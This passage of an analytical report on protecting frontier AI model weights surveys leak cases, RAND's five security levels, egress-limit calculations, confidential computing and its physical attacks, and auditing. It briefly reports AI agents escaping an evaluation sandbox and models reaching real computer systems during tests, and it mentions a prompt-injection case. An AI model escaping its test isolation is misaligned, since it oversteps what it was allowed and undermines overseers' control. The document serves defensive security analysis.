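| LLaMA, 2023 | Complete weights | Approved recipients passed on the files; delivery | Application process and licence | No, the copying took place outside Meta | Only on a recipient's network, and unlikely |
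| Google, 2022–2023 | Chip, system and software documents | Insider copied text into notes and uploaded PDFs; development | DLP logs, device checks, restricted access | Unlikely, as the programs were ordinary | Yes, by fingerprinting; Google detected a later upload |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Use of a restricted model | Contractor's login; evaluation | Selected users and login credentials | No, unless the group used a managed device | No |
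| Samsung, 2023 | Source code and a meeting transcript | Employees pasted text into a chatbot; delivery | Staff rules | No | Yes for the code; doubtful for the transcript |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Chat histories and secret keys | Database without a password; delivery | None on the open database | Unlikely | Only by scanning DeepSeek's stored data |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Potentially emails and files; no known victim | Prompt injection through an email; delivery | Injection filter and link restrictions | No | Unlikely |
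| Copilot fault, 2026 | Summaries of confidential emails | Error in the provider's code; delivery | Labels and a DLP rule | No | The DLP rule failed |
| Hugging Face and OpenAI, 2026 | Stored secrets | AI agents escaped a test; evaluation | Isolation of the test, which failed | Yes, on the servers | Unlikely |

Five of the eight cases occurred during delivery, but this does not establish that delivery is the most dangerous stage, because problems there are more likely to be reported. A finished service has far more users than an unfinished model, including security researchers looking for faults, while a checkpoint stolen from a training server has no users to report the theft.

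The cases are better evidence of how material gets out than of how often it does. One engineer copied documents for almost a year at a company with DLP, two-factor authentication and staff who analysed its logs, so the route existed there. We cannot estimate from that case how many other engineers have done the same, or how many gave up because a DLP tool blocked their first attempt. Companies rarely announce that a control worked. Google detected Ding's upload of December 2023, but the public knows this only because the case went to court.

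Prosecutors could charge a named employee who lived in California, but they would have much more difficulty charging an unidentified intruder abroad, so insiders may be overrepresented among documented thefts. None of the three theft cases involves an outsider who broke into a developer's systems and copied a secret weights file. Such thefts may be rare, or developers may not have noticed or disclosed them.

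In early 2023, an intruder took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an internal forum where staff discussed their work, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. OpenAI told its employees and board that April but not the public, reasoning that the intruder had taken no customer or partner data and appeared to have no government ties. Most people learned of the breach in 2024, when The New York Times reported it.

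## Expert assessments of model weight security

Few thefts of secret model weights are publicly known, so estimates of how well developers protect them rely heavily on expert judgement. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with specialists to describe how attackers might copy the weights of the most advanced models, and proposes five security levels that developers' policies now cite. The upper levels depend less on endpoint protection and data loss prevention (DLP) than on limiting who can reach the weights, capping the data that can leave a network, and decrypting weights only inside protected chips. Developers say they use some of these measures, but outsiders can rarely check whether they do.

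### How RAND built its scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models, and six were government security officials. The rest came from the security industry, had formerly worked at AI companies or specialised in insider threats. RAND listed an attack method if it found a real case in which the method had succeeded, if most of the experts who commented thought the method likely to emerge, or if several experts knew of cases that were not public.

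RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine groups. Some are ordinary intrusions, such as exploiting outdated software or guessing a password. Others include bribing an employee, tampering with equipment before delivery and carrying out an armed break-in. The list also includes model extraction and distillation. Endpoint protection does not stop a technician from removing a disk, and RAND stresses that strong defences against one group of methods do not make up for weak defences against another.

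The experts scored how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. RAND then assigned each defence to the level of the least capable attackers who could plausibly use the method it counters. Eight methods seemed feasible only for the two most capable classes, which consist mainly of states.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Two-factor login, access logs, commercial endpoint protection |
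| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few central copies, restricted interfaces, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, stripped-down workstations |
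| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, armed guards, no unaccompanied access |

Each level includes everything below it. Endpoint protection already appears at SL1, but DLP does not appear in RAND's summaries of any of the five levels. From SL3 upwards, RAND emphasizes reducing opportunities to copy weights. It suggests, for example, that no more than 20 people should be able to make copies.

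RAND also recommends two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 1 in 10 chance of getting past each layer, two layers would reduce the chance of success to 1 in 100 and four to 1 in 10,000. This holds only if the layers are independent, which they are not if an attacker can switch off all four by taking over one administrator's account.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

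### What developers say they do

When Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale and differs from RAND's SL3. Anthropic's policy at the time covered ordinary insiders but not highly skilled ones or those working for a state. In its report on the protections, Anthropic conceded that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

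One control is two-party authorisation, which means an employee needs a colleague's approval to access the weights. This stops an employee acting alone or a thief with one stolen account, but not two employees working together or a thief who controls both employees' computers. At SL4, RAND adds a waiting period of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that handles the weights. The delay gives other staff time to notice a change that a thief proposed and approved overnight.

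Anthropic also uses binary allow-listing, under which a computer runs only approved programs. This blocks new malware that ordinary anti-malware software may not recognise because nobody has analysed it. A thief can still misuse an approved program, such as a file-copying tool. RAND's stripped-down workstations reduce that risk because they offer fewer functions to misuse. Storing the weights centrally also helps, because fewer machines need guarding if researchers cannot make their own copies.

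The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. For models that could automate AI research or help design new biological weapons, it recommends that the industry reach roughly SL4, but it does not commit Anthropic to reaching that level alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had previously promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place. Anthropic now argues that some of those promises make sense only if competitors match them, because otherwise it would fall behind. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise used RAND's levels as recommendations for the whole industry.

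This argument is reasonable when several developers have similar models, since a thief can choose the least protected one. It is weaker for a developer whose model is well ahead of the others, because no other company's weights would be an equal substitute.

In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that one aim was to improve "the security guarding its model weights" and that no particular incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) adds that Amodei may extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory. A costly delay is better evidence of concern about weight security than a written promise. It also suggests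 that Anthropic considered its existing security inadequate for the next model.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

An egress limit counts the bytes leaving a network without reading them, so encrypting or renaming the weights does not help a thief get past it, though either can defeat a DLP tool. Anthropic's 2025 controls included egress limits, which the company described as preliminary.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Copying it out at 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours. Under a cap of one gigabyte a day, it would take 1,000 days, which would give the owner much longer to notice the theft and might leave the thief with an outdated model.

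The thief may not need the whole file, however. RAND notes that models often still work well with only four bits per parameter. Many large models also consist of parts called experts and use only some of them for each token, so a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its actual size. The table shows how this assumption changes the estimate, and what happens if the thief finds ten channels that each allow one gigabyte a day.

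| What the thief takes | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 gigabyte a day | Over ten such channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full terabyte | 22 hours | 1,000 days | 100 days |
| All parameters at four bits (500 GB) | 11 hours | 500 days | 50 days |
| A quarter of those (125 GB) | 2.8 hours | 125 days | 12.5 days |
| A tenth of the original size (100 GB) | 2.2 hours | 100 days | 10 days |
| The insurer's fraud model (16 GB) | 21 minutes | 16 days | 1.6 days |

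A thief can compress model weights only so far. Moonshot's Kimi K3 stores 2.8 trillion parameters in 1.56 terabytes, which is already only about 4.5 bits per parameter, so a thief could not halve its size again without losing more quality. Using more channels is a simpler way around a cap on outbound data, so the cap must apply to the total leaving the network. A network cap also does not protect a backup stored elsewhere or stop somebody from carrying a drive out of the building.

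RAND's examples for SL3 show how hard it is to choose a limit. In one, up to 50 researchers may each take out one gigabyte a month, for a combined 600 gigabytes a year. A single dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to remove 100 gigabytes, but a thief who controlled all 50 accounts would need two months. The other example limits the total to 1 per cent of the weights per year, which is only 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model.

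RAND recommends that hardware enforce the cap at SL4, for instance through cables with limited bandwidth, and gives 5 per cent of the weights per year as an example limit. For a one-terabyte model, that is about 137 megabytes a day. A server producing 2,000 tokens a second for customers, at four bytes each, would send about 691 megabytes a day, five times the limit, and a large service runs many such servers. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought it was ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

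On these figures, egress limits suit a very large model used mainly inside the company. They would protect the insurer's fraud model much less, and an attacker could copy out an adapter of less than a gigabyte within a day. They are also a poor defence against distillation, since even a million of a model's answers take up little space.

### Decrypting the weights only inside protected hardware

Confidential computing keeps the weights readable only inside a trusted execution environment, the sealed part of the hardware that Cohere uses for customers' prompts. In a typical design, the hardware computes a hash of the program it has loaded and signs it with a secret key, a step called attestation. A separate service checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved programs. If both checks pass, the service releases the key to the weights in a form that only this environment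 can read. The hardware decrypts the weights internally and outputs only the model's answers.

Confidential computing could stop the attack that Pattern Labs and Anthropic described, in which an attacker hijacks an administrator's account, changes the access policy and decrypts the weights. The attacker could start the approved program but could not read its memory or get the key for a different program, unless the hijacked account also controlled the list of approved programs. An endpoint agent cannot offer this protection because it depends on an operating system that the attacker may already control. RAND found overwhelming agreement on the value of confidential computing, although the GPU version was not ready for production in 2024.

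The approved programs must also be hard to misuse. RAND gives the example of code that returns one weight at a time. A researcher might need it for debugging, but somebody could run it repeatedly to get the whole model. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, warn that current systems cannot prevent attackers from combining individually approved operations to extract data. One remedy is to permit only larger, fixed operations that developers have checked separately and in combination, but this makes the software harder to build.

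Physical access to the server makes further attacks possible. In October 2025, academic researchers published three, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that use a cheap device placed between a processor and its memory chips. TEE.fail needed less than $1,000 of equipment and worked on servers with modern DDR5 memory. The researchers recovered secret attestation keys from Intel processors. An attacker with these keys can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. The researchers also used the keys to get around Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs.

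An attack on a processor can affect the GPU because the two depend on each other. Thiergart and colleagues explain that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs rely on a protected environment in the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. They add that commercial products come with no guarantee that they will withstand physical attacks. If the insurer used confidential computing on its rented servers, it would no longer have to trust the cloud company's remote administrators with the fraud model's weights, but it would still have to trust the people who can open the machines.

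### Work on the highest level

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that works with security staff from AI companies. They assume an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The March 2026 draft therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips.

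The draft proposes a research network with no outside connection. Machines that need direct access to the weights are kept in "weight enclaves" inside this network. Each enclave occupies a single site, runs only tested and signed programs, and has a hardware cap on outgoing data. The draft reproduces general NIST guidance that lists DLP among the tools against data theft, but relies on the cap if detection fails. Developers can stay below the cap by deleting the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted drives, which may make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

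A model on an isolated network cannot serve the public over the internet, so the draft is mainly intended for a company that uses its most capable model internally to automate AI research. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. It also thought that AI systems might be able to automate the work of large research teams as early as 2027. If both estimates are right, such systems could exist before isolated networks are available to protect them.

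One response is to involve the government. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach the highest security level. Nevo also co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, which expected developers to need help from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without such help.

Protecting the weights does not protect the knowledge of how to build them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five security levels to this knowledge and lists 44 ways to steal it. An egress limit does little to prevent such theft, because an employee can pass on some insights in a short conversation and a visitor may read others from a screen.

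### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. The law does not set a security level or require particular controls, and developers may redact details to protect their security. They must report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury, so a theft that causes no known physical harm may stay secret.

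The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the models that pose the greatest risks. Signatories set a security goal of protecting against at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. For unreleased weights, the code's measures include a register of every storage location, encryption, and alerts when somebody copies weights to an unmanaged device. A DLP agent could provide such alerts. Signatories must also report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it.

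METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a sample framework based mainly on the EU code, with example wording and blanks to fill in. It helps companies that want to comply, but a company could also adopt the wording without installing any of the controls. A published framework therefore shows what a developer has promised but is poor evidence that the developer has done it.

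### Judging defences that outsiders cannot inspect

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic issued a safety report that corrected an earlier report on its safeguards. Bioweapon filters are part of the same ASL-3 protections as the egress limits. The new report also described contractors who had obtained an API key and used models outside their assigned work, although nobody took any weights. The episode is a reason to want someone outside a company to verify its descriptions of its safeguards, though it does not suggest that Anthropic's weight security has failed.

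Independent checks remain limited, and none of the steps described here is a published audit of weight security. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading developers' frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request an outside review of its risk reports. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August report. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that outside evaluators with access similar to employees' have begun work at Anthropic, and calls for laws on testing and auditing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also announced plans for an independent review with METR, after the company's models had gained access to real computer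 systems during tests.

Developers have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret, since publishing them would help attackers. Anthropic redacts its public roadmap partly for this reason, though its full-time employees and board can read the complete version. But secrecy makes outside assessments hard to verify. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on AI companies' internal models, rates the security of frontier companies as broadly equivalent to SL3. That may be right, but confirming it would require knowing who can copy the weights, which programs can read them and whether any forgotten backups exist.

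Attackers' methods are also secret. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by the most capable states never became public. Officials who have seen such attacks may be unable to publish the evidence, and the people who know a company's defences best usually work for it. RAND's scores combine knowledge of attacks and defences, but they assume an average technology company with only SL1 security. They are useful for choosing which defences to build, but not for estimating the chance that a particular laboratory's weights will be stolen.

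*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors examine confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on, with four levels of assurance. For weight security, an auditor could try to send a dummy file the size of the weights out of the protected network, then report whether the egress limit blocked the transfer, without disclosing the limit. RAND recommends similar exercises at SL4, done both by hand and with continuously running software. If the limit held, the test would be much stronger evidence than a company's own statement, though it would cover only the routes the auditor tried.
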